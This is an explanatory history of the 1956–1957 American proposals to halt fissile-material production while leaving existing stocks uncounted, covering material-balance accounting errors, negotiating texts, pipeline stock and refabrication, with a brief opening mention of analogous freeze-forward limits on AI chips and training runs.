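# The 1956–1957 proposals to stop making fissile material while leaving existing stocks uncounted, and what they imply for limits on AI

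## What is a fissile production cutoff, and why could past production not be fully counted?

A fissile production cutoff is a commitment by states to stop making fissile material for nuclear weapons after an agreed date. Fissile material, called "fissionable material" in documents of the 1950s, means plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear explosion. The United States proposed a cutoff to the Soviet Union in 1956 and 1957. Everything produced after the cutoff would go to non-weapons uses under international inspection. States would keep most of the material they had already made, and nobody would count all of it. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, quotes Dwight D. Eisenhower, the first American president to propose a cutoff, as arguing that a ban on the bomb was not yet technically feasible and that a cutoff could come first.

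A freeze-forward bargain is an agreement that limits future production or activity and exempts what already exists. Some proposals for artificial intelligence would do this by capping new chips or new training runs while leaving alone the chips and models that companies and governments already hold. The 1950s version was based on the fact that no government knew exactly how much fissile material it had made.

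### The two materials, and stock and flow

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different atomic weight) that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2005), the U.S. Department of Energy's official history of American production, defines uranium as highly enriched once that share reaches 20 percent. The United States first separated the isotopes electromagnetically at the Y-12 Plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Gaseous diffusion plants at Oak Ridge and at Portsmouth, Ohio, made most of the rest of its highly enriched uranium. They pumped a uranium gas through a cascade, a long series of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules, which contained uranium-235, passed through each barrier slightly more readily.

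Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant then dissolves the intensely radioactive fuel and separates out the plutonium. Burr describes two of these plants at Hanford, in Washington State. One could process up to 12 tons of irradiated fuel rods a day, and the other, which opened in 1956, was more than 1,000 feet long. Hanford's nine reactors made 67.4 metric tons of plutonium over their lifetime, and five at Savannah River, South Carolina, made 36.1 tons, according to World Nuclear News' *US details plutonium stocks*.

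Fissile material limits the number of weapons because making it takes installations on this scale. Every weapon needs a certain amount, since a chain reaction dies out below a certain mass, while the other parts of a bomb come from industries that most large states already have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount from which one weapon could be made, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A ton of plutonium is 125 significant quantities, but this is only a rough guide to the number of weapons, since a good designer gets more out of a ton than a poor one.

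A cutoff stops the flow of material (the amount made each year) but leaves the stock (the amount already made) in place. If a state has 20 tons and makes 5 tons a year, a cutoff that holds for five years leaves it with 20 tons instead of 45. The cutoff prevents more production the faster the state is producing when it starts. Radioactive decay removes almost none of the existing stock. In the American plutonium account, it removed about 0.5 tons out of more than 110 in 65 years. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that many weapons also use, has a short half-life, so a cutoff that stopped tritium production would slowly weaken existing arsenals. Burr recounts that Eisenhower's advisers argued over this effect.

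### The London Subcommittee

The United States put its proposals to a subcommittee of the twelve-nation UN Disarmament Commission. Its members were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The subcommittee began work in 1954 and was commonly called the London Subcommittee because it usually met there. The two sessions that matter most for the cutoff ran from March to May 1956 and from March to September 1957. In the UN verbatim record of the subcommittee's 151st meeting, the Soviet government describes the task as framing an agreement to prohibit atomic and hydrogen weapons and substantially reduce armed forces, under international control.

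Four of the subcommittee's five members were Western allies. In March and April 1955 they submitted three joint papers, on the timing of disarmament, force reductions and controls, and the Soviet Union accepted none of them. Other governments wanted to join the talks. In December 1955 Syria proposed adding seven countries to the parent commission, including India, Sweden and Yugoslavia, and expanding the subcommittee as appropriate. The Soviet Union supported the idea. The United Nations' *First Committee, 810th Meeting* (1955) records that the United States and Britain argued against enlarging the commission then.

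### How the accounting works, and how it fails

At the same December meeting, the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, said practically every speaker in the debate had recognised that no known scientific method could fully account for nuclear weapons materials. This problem shaped the whole proposal. Lodge called it a technical fact that only new technical developments could change.

The method in question is the material balance, and it resembles a shop's stocktaking. The operator of a plant begins with the quantity in the books at the last count, adds receipts and subtracts removals. The result is the amount that ought to be present. Staff then measure what is actually there:

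inventory difference = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − measured inventory

A positive result means an apparent loss, and a negative result means an apparent gain. Until 1978 American officials called this result "material unaccounted for". A balance for a whole country uses the same calculation for every plant, starting from the first day of production.

Each term in the formula has its own errors. For plutonium, the first entry is uncertain because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a freshly irradiated fuel rod. Operators calculated the amount from reactor models, which were rough in the early decades. Some material also remains in the plant as holdup, the metal and powder that cling to ducts, processing equipment and gloveboxes (the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium). Operators can't measure holdup well until they dismantle the plant. The U.S. Department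 of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) reports that workers found 0.3 tons of plutonium previously recorded as missing when they closed and cleaned out Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for weapons. Similar work at Hanford recovered 0.1 tons.

Plutonium in waste was even harder to account for. Plants discarded it in liquids, rags, filters and scrap, usually as traces in a large volume of other material, and the instruments of the 1950s measured such mixtures badly. The department later revised its figures for the waste that Rocky Flats sent for burial in Idaho. For the fiscal years 1954 to 1957, the total rose from 5.5 kilograms of plutonium in the original records to 49 kilograms. For the full period to 1970, it rose from 332.5 to 1,101.2 kilograms, even though the revision lowered the figures for 1967 and 1968. The error for the first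 four years comes to only about five significant quantities, but it is a ninefold error in one category of one plant's accounts, made by a government with no reason to deceive itself.

Clerical problems also make past production harder to count. Records before the late 1960s were on paper, and officials had compiled some of them for purposes other than accounting. In its uranium history, the U.S. Department of Energy corrected the cumulative inventory difference for one Oak Ridge plant from −43 to +113 kilograms of uranium-235, because someone had used the figure for 1987 alone as the running total. It also raised its figure for the country's total production of highly enriched uranium from 994 to 1,045.4 tons.

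If these errors were purely random, a long production history would help, because overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel. Suppose a plant measures *n* batches of mass *m*, each with an independent random error of typical size *s*, as a fraction of the batch. The error in the total then grows only with the square root of the number of batches, as *s* × *m* × √*n*. A bias *b* that affects every batch in the same direction never cancels, and contributes *b* × *m* × *n*. With 10-kilogram batches, a random error of 5 percent and a bias of 1 percent, the two compare as follows:

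| Total output | Number of batches | Error from random variation | Error from bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ton | 100 | 5 kg | 10 kg |
| 100 tons | 10,000 | 50 kg | 1,000 kg |

These inputs are invented, but the real errors do include biases. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* explains that small unmeasured amounts in waste add up year after year and keep the differences from averaging out to zero. Consistent with this, the chapter *Plutonium Removals* in the department's 1996 plutonium history notes that the sites with the highest throughput also had the largest inventory differences. Throughput can be much larger than output because the same metal may go through a plant several times as scrap or recycled fuel, and each pass adds its own errors.

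So a percentage error that would be harmless in a small programme becomes an arsenal in a large one.

### The American figures

The United States has published more about its own production than most nuclear states. For plutonium the latest full account runs to September 2009:

| Plutonium, 1944–2009 | Metric tons |
| --- | --- |
| Produced in government production reactors | 103.4 |
| Acquired from research reactors, foreign countries and US industry | 8.3 |
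| Used in tests and war, discarded, decayed, consumed in reactors or transferred | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Inventory difference | −2.4 |
| Inventory in September 2009 | 95.4 |

For highly enriched uranium, the published balance runs to September 1996 and counts only the uranium-235. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* lists acquisitions of 864.4 tons, an inventory of 620.3 tons and an inventory difference of 3.2 tons. *U.S. Declassifies Highly Enriched Uranium Inventory* (Aftergood, 2016) reported that the stock, counting all isotopes, fell from 740.7 tons in 1996 to 585.6 tons in 2013.

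Converted into significant quantities, the two differences are:

- Plutonium: 2,400 kg ÷ 8 kg = 300 significant quantities, from 2.1 percent of everything acquired.
- Uranium-235: 3,200 kg ÷ 25 kg = 128 significant quantities, from 0.4 percent of everything acquired.

The total is 428 significant quantities. This is a lifetime total, so it gives little indication of the exact position in 1957, though according to the 1996 plutonium chapter, 68 percent of the plutonium difference arose before the late 1960s. No one claims that 428 bombs' worth of material went missing. The department expects understated waste to explain much of the plutonium difference. If it included the revised Idaho figures in the balance, that difference would drop to about 1.6 tons, or about 200 significant quantities.

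In other respects, the published differences understate how much remains unknown. They are net figures, so an apparent gain of 422 kilograms of uranium-235 at Savannah River offsets part of an apparent loss of 1,017 kilograms at Y-12. The uranium total also leaves out material inside the diffusion cascades, because there is no practical way to separate out the share of their inventory difference that belongs to the small highly enriched portion. The uranium-235 balance closes to a tenth of a ton, but only with the 3.2 tons entered as a removal. When the department calculated the balance for total uranium, the books came out 9.6 tons below the actual inventory, which it attributed to missing records of blending at Y-12 before 1976.

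The amount of plutonium in waste is also uncertain. The department put it at 9.7 tons in 2009, up from 3.9 tons in the 1994 account; most of the increase was new waste, and the rest came largely from corrections to old estimates. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary independent estimate of 12.7 tons discarded over the same 65 years. The 3-ton gap between the two estimates is larger than the whole official inventory difference, though they may not count quite the same things.

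The owner could establish this much with unrestricted access, decades of hindsight and several dismantled factories. A foreign inspector in 1957 would have had none of these.

### Honest error and concealment

A material balance compares an operator's records with the material presented for measurement, so it tests an honest operator fairly well but is weak at detecting deliberate concealment. One state might produce 50 tons of plutonium and honestly be unable to find 2 percent of it, which is one ton. A second state might produce the same amount, hide one ton in a bunker and report it as lost in processing. Inspectors would see identical accounts. A third state might never record the hidden ton, and its accounts would look better than the honest state's. Inspectors can narrow the range by reconstructing past output from the plants themselves, but every such method also has a margin of error,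 which is again a percentage of a large total.

A government has ways to tell error from theft within its own country. The department wrote in 1996 that it would be imprudent to rule out theft as the cause of a small difference, so it and its contractors investigated each one. If they found no sign of a break-in or insider involvement, they thought a malicious cause less likely. This reasoning is sound when the suspect is a thief, but it doesn't help when the suspect is the government itself, which employs the guards.

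American officials had reached this conclusion before they had a cutoff proposal. On 4 January 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles met the heads of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to review disarmament policy. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955) records Major General Herbert Loper, for Defense, as saying that no plan could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, because it was impossible to account fully for past production. He argued that continuing to call for elimination would endanger the free nations, and that it might be better to seek a reduction. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the commission, agreed that nobody could ever be sure the weapons were gone. Robert Bowie of the State Department observed that inspection grew harder as inventories grew, and suggested that governments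 might test it on something narrower and examine a system to assure "the cessation of nuclear fuel production". Dulles was not persuaded, and thought it would be easier to reach agreement with the Soviets on matters other than arms.

Both sides soon said much of this in the subcommittee. In March 1955 the American delegation said that the difficulty of accounting for all past production of nuclear materials raised doubt whether any foreseeable plan could completely guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons. On 10 May the Soviet Union, referring to secret manufacture rather than past production, conceded that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading an agreement and making atomic and hydrogen weapons.

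## What did the United States propose between March 1956 and August 1957?

Between March 1956 and August 1957, the United States set out the idea that governments could agree to stop making material for nuclear weapons even if they couldn't prove they had given up all the weapons they already had. It did so in a series of letters, working papers and internal drafts. In all of them, the main limit was on future production and depended on inspection. Over this period, the United States changed when the cutoff would begin and what else the Soviet Union would have to accept.

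| Version | Cutoff date | Inspection condition | Tied to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eisenhower's letter to Bulganin, 1 March 1956 | None | "Suitable and safeguarded arrangements" | Possibly contributions of material to an international agency |
| US working paper in London, 3 April 1956 | During a first phase of disarmament | Part of a safeguarded programme | Conventional arms limits, protection against surprise attack, test limits |
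| Stassen's report, 29 June 1956 (internal) | 1 July 1957 | System complete before that date | Listed beside a test halt, transfers and limits on missile tests |
| Policy of 21 November 1956, followed by the UN memorandum of 12 January 1957 | One month after inspection works | "Satisfactorily functioning" system | Test limits, outer space, surprise attack |
| Decisions of 25 May 1957 (internal) | One month after installation, so about August 1959 or later | Installation in "July 1959 or later" | 12-month test suspension and all other provisions |
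| Stassen's memorandum to Zorin, 31 May 1957 | 1 April 1959, or as soon as possible afterwards | Installation by 1 March 1959 | 10-month test suspension |
| Position paper, June 1957 (internal) | July 1959 or later | Adequate system in place a month earlier | 12-month test suspension and all other provisions |
| Eisenhower's statement, 21 August 1957 | Within a test suspension of up to two years | Installation within the same period | The test suspension |
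| Four-power paper, 29 August 1957 | Within a month of installation | International system | All other provisions |

### The letter and the first working paper

Eisenhower made the first offer in a letter of 1 March 1956 to Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, who had just rejected his "open skies" plan again. Under that plan, each country would photograph the other from the air. According to an American chronology of the talks, which ICAAD hosts in a collection of nuclear documents, Eisenhower offered to work out arrangements so that future production of fissile material anywhere in the world would no longer add to the stockpiles of explosive weapons. He suggested combining this with his "Atoms for Peace" proposal of December 1953, under which governments would contribute uranium and fissile material from their existing stocks to an international atomic agency.

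Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament and head of the American delegation to the London Subcommittee, turned the offer into a negotiating text. In March his delegation had mostly proposed smaller steps, such as a trial of aerial inspection over a strip 300 miles long and 100 miles wide in each country, and an exchange of technical missions to study methods of control. The working paper of 3 April went much further. According to the ICAAD chronology, it laid out the first phase of a comprehensive disarmament programme, which combined Eisenhower's nuclear proposals with limits on conventional arms and provisions against surprise attack. The Soviet Union did not accept it.

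The next day, at the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1190* (1956), an official named Paul Foster recommended general agreement with Stassen's plan but pointed out that it differed from the sentence the commission had sponsored in the Bulganin letter. That sentence kept future production from increasing weapons stockpiles. Stassen's paper committed all future production to peaceful purposes and also proposed transferring material from past production to the IAEA, which did not yet exist (twelve governments had recently met to draft its statute). Strauss said somebody should tell Stassen about the difference. He didn't have a quorum, so the commission made no decision.

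Foster was right about the sentence the commission had sponsored, but Eisenhower had also revived the idea of contributions from existing stocks, so the letter as a whole was closer to Stassen's paper than Foster's remark suggests. Stassen made past production part of a disarmament plan, and his stricter wording on future production may have mattered as much. Under the Bulganin letter, a country could arguably have kept making weapons material to replace what it used in tests, provided its stockpile did not grow. Stassen's wording would have ruled this out.

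The United States put limits on nuclear testing last, after the harder task of limiting nuclear weapons. On 27 March the Soviet Union had proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests without waiting for any wider agreement. The American paper provided only that a new armaments council would limit and monitor tests "in an agreed manner". Stassen explained on 23 April that the United States would accept restrictions on testing once the parties had agreed to limit nuclear weapons and had satisfactorily carried out that agreement.

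### From a date to a condition

After the London session ended in May, Stassen proposed a date for the cutoff. The Eisenhower Library's *Summary of Conference at White House* (1956) quotes several paragraphs of the report he sent the president on 29 June. In paragraph A he recommended that after 1 July 1957 all production of fissile material come under effective international inspection and all new material go to non-weapons purposes. Inspectors would have to finish installing their system before that date. Under paragraph E, states with nuclear weapons would negotiate "equitable reciprocal transfer" of past production to supervised peaceful uses in successive instalments, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would each keep "a very substantial nuclear weapons capability" for the conceivable future.

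In paragraph F, Stassen recommended ending nuclear tests, also after 1 July 1957. A government could then stop tests and production on the same day, which was already very different from the April position. He did not make either measure a condition of the other, at least in the passages the summary quotes.

Eisenhower discussed the report with his advisers on 11 September 1956, and the military objected both to the date and to stopping production at all. Strauss argued that nobody could complete an inspection system by July 1957, and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a reliable one would ever be practical. Dulles suggested 31 December 1957, or as soon afterwards as an effective system was in place. Eisenhower did not set a date. He asked the departments for a joint paper by 15 October on limiting production and on limiting or ending tests, and said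 any such limits must wait until inspection was working.

The policy Eisenhower approved on 21 November dropped the calendar date. According to Burr, the cutoff would take effect one month after the establishment of "a satisfactorily functioning inspections system". This met Strauss's objection, because American officials no longer had to promise a system by a set date. It also let any party postpone the cutoff without breaking a promise, by admitting inspectors slowly or arguing long enough about the system's design. To address this, later drafts committed the parties to cooperate in "prompt" design and installation, but nobody defined "prompt".

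In December Edmund Gullion, a diplomat on the disarmament staff, drafted a position paper on the cutoff. Burr notes that it still left issues unresolved, including whether governments would have to disclose their past stockpiles or allow others to verify them, as the June report had seemed to imply.

The United States took the proposal to the UN General Assembly in a memorandum of 12 January 1957, which Lodge presented. Time reported that the powers were to agree on future production first and might then work out a formula for transfers. The memorandum also covered nuclear tests, outer space and surprise attack, and it left the details of inspection to negotiation. According to Burr's summary, once production was under control, governments were supposed to be able to establish how much they had made in the past and set the size of the transfers accordingly. This is surprising, because two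 years earlier Loper and Strauss had told Dulles that a full account of past production was impossible. A rough estimate might have been enough to set the size of a transfer, but by May American officials had a simpler method that would work even if neither side knew the other's total. They would write a fixed ratio between the American and Soviet contributions into the treaty.

### The decisions of 25 May 1957

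On 18 March the Soviet Union proposed its own two-stage programme, which would end the manufacture of nuclear weapons in the second stage, in 1959. On 30 April it submitted a shorter list of partial measures and asked the subcommittee to treat a halt to nuclear tests separately, as the most urgent question.

Eisenhower met his advisers on 25 May to decide how far the United States could go to meet this. Stassen's delegation recorded the result in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee* (1957). The delegation estimated that the treaty would take effect in July 1958 and that inspectors would have a system for fissile material in place in "July 1959 or later". One month after the system was in place, the three nuclear powers would devote all new material to non-weapons purposes. They would keep the right to refabricate existing weapons and would transfer old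 material "to only a limited degree".

The United States had now reversed the sequence it proposed in April 1956. All parties would stop testing on the day the treaty took effect, at least a year before the cutoff and before anyone had installed a monitoring system. The suspension would last 12 months, after which the United States intended to resume testing unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

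These two measures were part of a much larger package. The United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their forces to 2.5 million men and place agreed quantities of weapons in depots under international supervision. They would open zones to aerial inspection and ground posts. Every state other than the three nuclear powers would give up making or possessing nuclear weapons. A party could suspend its obligations if another party committed an important violation, or if any state's actions endangered its security. The last paragraph made the provisions "inseparable parts of a whole", unless the text provided otherwise.

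### Stassen's memorandum to Zorin

On 31 May, six days after the White House meeting, Stassen gave Valerian Zorin, head of the Soviet delegation, an informal paper on the new American position. Stassen (1957), in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, described the paper as a basis for discussion and promised formal proposals later. The paper contained 35 numbered paragraphs, many with figures and dates.

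Stassen called the test suspension and the cutoff "inseparable". The United States would favourably consider the Soviet proposal for a temporary halt to tests if the Soviet Union favourably considered an end to the manufacture of fissile material for weapons. He conceded that waiting for an inspection system before stopping tests had disadvantages, so the suspension would begin at once. The cutoff would begin only once inspectors could monitor the places where states produced and used fissile material and the stockpiles of material made after the cutoff.

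Stassen departed from the May decisions on timing. He proposed installing inspection by 1 March 1959, with the cutoff one month later or as soon as possible after that, and he shortened the test suspension from 12 months to 10. He presented the date to Zorin as a concession. The Soviet Union had not responded to an earlier American proposal that used 1 March 1958, and its own March programme had called for manufacture to end in 1959. The date looked less like a concession from Washington's side, because Stassen had brought the estimate forward by at least four months.

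The changes look minor, but together they altered how the two measures fitted. Stassen's memorandum gave no date for the treaty to take effect. With the delegation's estimate of 1 July 1958, the schedules compare as follows:

| Event | Decisions of 25 May | Stassen's memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty takes effect and tests stop | July 1958 | July 1958 |
| Inspection system installed | July 1959 or later | 1 March 1959 |
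| Cutoff | August 1959 or later | 1 April 1959 |
| Test suspension runs out | July 1959 | May 1959 |

Under the May decisions, the test suspension would have ended before the cutoff began, so the United States would have been free to test again just when it expected the Soviet Union to stop making weapons material. In Stassen's version, the cutoff began a month before the suspension ended. His schedule was more coherent, but it depended on setting up inspection in about eight months, and Strauss had called a similar period too short the previous September.

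Stassen also changed what would happen when the suspension ended. Under the May decisions, the United States intended to resume testing unless there was an agreement to the contrary. Stassen told Zorin that an international board of control could order the halt to continue once the monitoring system was in place, or could limit the size of later tests. This left open the possibility of an indefinite halt, although the United States would probably have kept a veto, since the May decisions required both its vote and the Soviet Union's for the board's significant decisions.

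Stassen also left out the reservation that each nuclear power would keep a very substantial nuclear capability, and he offered to split the transfers 53 to 47, where Washington had approved 55 to 45. He stayed within his limits on troop numbers, mentioning a second reduction to 2.1 million men when he was allowed to discuss one to as low as 2 million. He was less careful about Europe. The May decisions gave the NATO allies "a full voice" in any inspection zone there, but Stassen told Zorin that the zone the Soviet Union had proposed would have to move east and north. He added that the states concerned would have to consent.

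In the memorandum, Stassen admitted that the United States did not know exactly how much fissile material the Soviet Union had already devoted to weapons, or how much more it would produce before 1 April 1959. Anything either country made before the cutoff would join the stocks that the agreement would mostly leave alone, so moving the date from July 1957 to April 1959 added 21 months of production by both countries to those stocks.

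### How the allies and Washington reacted

The French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, sent word of his "strong objection" within a day and insisted that the four Western powers consult fully before anyone submitted proposals to the Soviets. Washington also had questions, and Stassen (1957), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, replied on 2 June that no "paper of U.S. proposals" had gone to the Soviets or the subcommittee. But later in the same telegram he explained why it had been imperative to hand over a copy of his "talking paper".

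Some British and French delegates had complained that the Soviet Union would use such a paper purely for propaganda. Stassen answered that he had drafted it to give the United States more propaganda advantage, and that a Soviet propaganda campaign would be "a cheap and quick way" of learning that Moscow was not serious. He also thought it impossible to negotiate something this complicated through interpreters without a written text. That was a good point, because so much depended on the exact wording about dates and past production.

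Stassen's defence was weaker on whether he had consulted the allies. He wrote that he had thoroughly consulted the British, French and Canadians on the outlines of the new position, and that Jules Moch, the French delegate, had known in advance that the Americans would talk to the Soviets. But Stassen did not claim that Moch had seen the 35-paragraph document.

On 7 June Eisenhower asked for a complete, clarified revision of the guidance that all the interested agencies could accept. He suggested calling it a "Tentative List of Proposals for Discussion with Western Allies". The resulting *Department of State Position Paper* restored the 12-month test suspension and made the terms for ending it stricter. The United States would resume tests "immediately" after 12 months unless there was a satisfactory agreement by then. The estimated date for the cutoff became July 1959 or later, about a month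 earlier than the May decisions implied and roughly when the suspension would end.

The revision also restored the reservation on keeping nuclear weapons and added that parties could use material already on hand to finish weapons already being made. The United States now left the initiative on Europe to the West European governments and stated explicitly that a first agreement did not depend on an inspection zone there.

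Another change concerned what officials called the fourth-country problem, the spread of nuclear weapons beyond the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The June draft at first barred all other parties from making nuclear weapons from the day the treaty took effect, but officials later deleted that clause. The cutoff would still have stopped those countries from using newly produced material in weapons, though only from July 1959 or later. Without the clause, they would have had at least a year to produce material and make weapons from it.

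### The August offer and the four-power paper

The Western governments spent July aligning their positions. On 2 August Allan Noble, a minister at the British Foreign Office, told the House of Commons that Dulles and Pineau had been in London and that their talks would help the four powers present further proposals (Hansard, 1957).

The main new element was a longer test suspension. Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, announced on 21 August that the United States would accept a suspension of up to two years if the Soviet Union agreed that, within that period, a permanent halt to making fissile material for weapons would start and inspection systems would be in place. Canada, France and Britain joined the offer. The United States would continue testing as its security required until an agreement took effect.

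The longer period fixed the mismatch in the May schedule. If the treaty took effect in July 1958, the suspension could last until July 1960, about a year past the estimated cutoff date, in case inspection took longer than planned. The two-year limit also gave the United States some protection against delay, since it could resume testing if the cutoff had not begun.

Two years was also within the Soviet Union's proposed range. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957), the Soviet government had proposed suspending tests for two or three years, with control posts in the three nuclear powers and the Pacific. The two sides were now close on the length of a suspension, and both accepted some monitoring, but they disagreed about whether to link a suspension to other disarmament measures. On 27 August, six days after Eisenhower's statement,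 the Soviet government repeated that it wanted to settle the tests independently of any other disarmament question. It argued that only three countries were testing and that supervising a halt would need no complicated machinery.

The four Western members submitted their joint paper, *Proposals for Partial Measures of Disarmament*, on 29 August. According to Burr, the cutoff would take effect within a month after an international inspection system was installed, as in the November 1956 policy. The paper also covered armed forces and nuclear tests. To address the fourth-country problem, each party would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons out of its control or accept them from others. This was close to what remained in the June draft after the deletion.

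The American drafts since May had treated their provisions as inseparable, and the four governments now included this condition in the public offer. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* quotes Section XI, which offered the paper for negotiation "on the understanding that its provisions are inseparable". Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reported that Western and neutral governments as well as the Soviet bloc had widely criticised this condition at the General Assembly that autumn.

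The clause went further than the exchange Stassen had outlined to Zorin, in which the nuclear bargain was mainly a test suspension in return for a cutoff. In *Tabs A–E to Memorandum From Farley to John Foster Dulles*, Farley later described the cutoff as a key element of the August paper, but said it would take effect only if the Soviet Union accepted everything else. A Soviet government willing to stop both testing and production would still have had to settle troop levels and the rest of the package before doing either under this agreement.

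## Where did the line between old and new material fall, and how would transfers have worked?

A cutoff date divides fissile material by when a country made it. On that date, some of the older material is in finished weapons, and some is in the pipeline, meaning it has left the production plants but is still being made into weapon parts. There may also be an unassigned reserve. A treaty that restricts only future production does not cover any of this material, so a country with a large reserve could keep building new bombs for years after it stopped making plutonium.

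### Material in the pipeline

Other governments noticed this gap before the United States had decided what to do about it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957), Stassen, back from London during the Easter recess, told Dulles, Strauss and other officials on 20 April 1957 that the Russians were worried because the American position set no limit on making weapons from stocks on hand at the cutoff. The British and French were suspicious about this too. Stassen thought the United States would have to assure other countries that it did not intend to keep making "unlimited supplies of new weapons", and suggested limiting either the time or the quantity.

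Strauss didn't think this was a serious problem. He said the pipeline ran directly from the production plants to weapons and there was no excess material. Even the material the United States was going to allocate to its allies' power programmes would come out of current weapons production. Stassen asked whether the United States could then accept a limit of two months. Strauss wanted to talk to Allen Dulles, the CIA director, before giving a firm answer, because the Russians might deduce something sensitive from the figure.

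Strauss had a reason to be careful, because a Soviet analyst who knew how long material spent in the pipeline and had an estimate of the amount there could work out the rate of production. The amount in the pipeline is roughly the production rate multiplied by the time the material spends there. For example, a country that makes 5 tons of plutonium a year and takes two months to turn it into weapons has about 0.83 tons in process at any moment. Even a country with no excess could therefore have a lot of material outside its weapons, since 0.83 tons is about 100 significant quantities.

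A two-month time limit would have restricted a country only to the weapons its factories could assemble in that time, so it would have done little to constrain one with a large reserve and spare factory capacity. A limit on quantity would have stopped such a country sooner, but somebody would have had to count the material going into the weapons.

The decisions of 25 May avoided both kinds of limit. In the State Department's text, the three nuclear powers would transfer to non-weapons uses any material "not already contained within nuclear weapons" once the cutoff took effect, so old material could stay in weapons use only if it was already inside a weapon. Stassen offered Zorin the same rule six days later and added that the United States did not expect to have "any appreciable amount" of material outside weapons, which fits what Strauss had said in April. But Stassen named only the United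 States and the Soviet Union, so his version apparently left Britain free to put its loose material into weapons.

The May rule addressed the complaint about new weapons from old stock. It also gave each country a reason to put as much material as it could into weapons before the cutoff, since it would lose the military use of whatever was left over. The cutoff was almost two years away, so a government would have had plenty of time to do this. A country whose weapons factories kept up with its production of fissile material, as Strauss said American factories did, would have lost the least.

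The June 1957 position paper was much more permissive. In a note to the cutoff clause, the State Department would have let parties use material on hand at the cutoff date to complete weapons "in course of manufacture", and to refabricate and maintain both those weapons and the ones they already had. The paper also dropped the May commitment to transfer all material outside weapons.

| Material on the cutoff date | Decisions of 25 May | June position paper | Four-power paper, 29 August |
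| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In finished weapons | Stays, apart from limited transfers | Stays, apart from limited transfers | Stays, apart from "equitable transfers" |
| In unfinished weapons | Goes to non-weapons uses, on a literal reading | Parties may finish the weapons | No specific clause |
| In a reserve | Goes to non-weapons uses | Parties may use it to finish, remake or maintain weapons | No specific clause |
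| Produced afterwards | Goes to non-weapons uses | Goes to non-weapons uses | Goes to non-weapons uses |

The June note did not define when manufacture begins. A government might say it began when workers cast the weapon's metal, or when somebody ordered the casing. The note also had no deadline or maximum quantity, though Stassen had said in April that one of these would be necessary to reassure other countries.

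The note also left unclear whether a party could use reserve material to start a new weapon. Since it listed only two permitted uses, a lawyer could argue that it excluded any others. Another lawyer could reply that the obligation covered only future production, so the parties didn't need permission to use old material. The question would have mattered most to a country with a large reserve.

The public offer of 29 August did not settle the question, because the text that Lay circulated to the National Security Council has no clause on unfinished weapons or loose stock. The natural reading is that a party could do what it liked with old material until it had agreed to transfer it.

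The August paper also let an International Board of Control decide when old material ended and new material began. The board had to certify that the inspection system was in place before the last month could begin. Its important decisions required the votes of all five governments on the London Subcommittee. If certification counted as an important decision, any of the five could delay it and so enlarge the exempt stock.

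### What refabrication permitted

Refabrication means remaking existing weapons into other weapons with the same fissile material. The United States was already doing this kind of work. On 15 May 1957 Strauss brought Eisenhower the Atomic Energy Commission's programme for the next fiscal year. Eisenhower approved it, but the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957) records that he asked whether the remodelling work had reached the stage of "overrefining".

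Two days later, officials meeting in Dulles's office reviewed Stassen's draft proposals. Greene (1957), in *Record of Actions and Decisions Taken at a Meeting*, lists the changes they wanted, including a statement that the cutoff did not exclude refabrication. The text of 25 May stated the right to refabricate weapons twice. It needed to be explicit because of the rule about material outside weapons. Plutonium taken out of an old bomb for recasting is no longer inside a weapon, so a strict inspector might have claimed it for peaceful uses.

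Stassen gave Zorin two reasons for keeping the right. The United States might want weapons that released fewer radioactive particles, and it might want to replace weapons for counter-attack with weapons for defence against air attack. He then added "and for other reasons", which left the purpose open.

Both reasons he named came from arguments inside the American government. In the April meeting, Strauss had said that the United States could now make a family of weapons that produced less strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that was alarming the public about fallout. The concern about air defence was older. At the White House in September 1956, according to the Eisenhower Library's record, Strauss wanted at least two more years of stockpiling, particularly for defensive weapons, and Radford said the country was short of them. Refabrication could supply some of these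 weapons without new material, but it would use up weapons of other types.

Refabrication could also increase the number of weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 bombs with 10 kilograms of plutonium in each, and its designers find a way to use only 5. It could then make 200 bombs from the same ton of plutonium, ignoring losses in processing. The proposals limited the material available for weapons but had no clause to stop a government from making better use of it.

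The June paper went further by letting parties refabricate weapons with any material they held at the cutoff, including material that had never been in a weapon. A country could take apart an old bomb and add plutonium from its reserve when it built the replacement. The paper also let parties maintain their weapons with existing material, though tritium would still decay.

The nuclear test suspension would have limited all this somewhat, because designers are reluctant to rely on an untested weapon. Strauss said the weapons with less strontium-90 would have been impossible without a vigorous testing programme. But under the June schedule the United States could have resumed testing, and tried new designs for its old material, at about the time the cutoff began.

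### How the transfers would have worked

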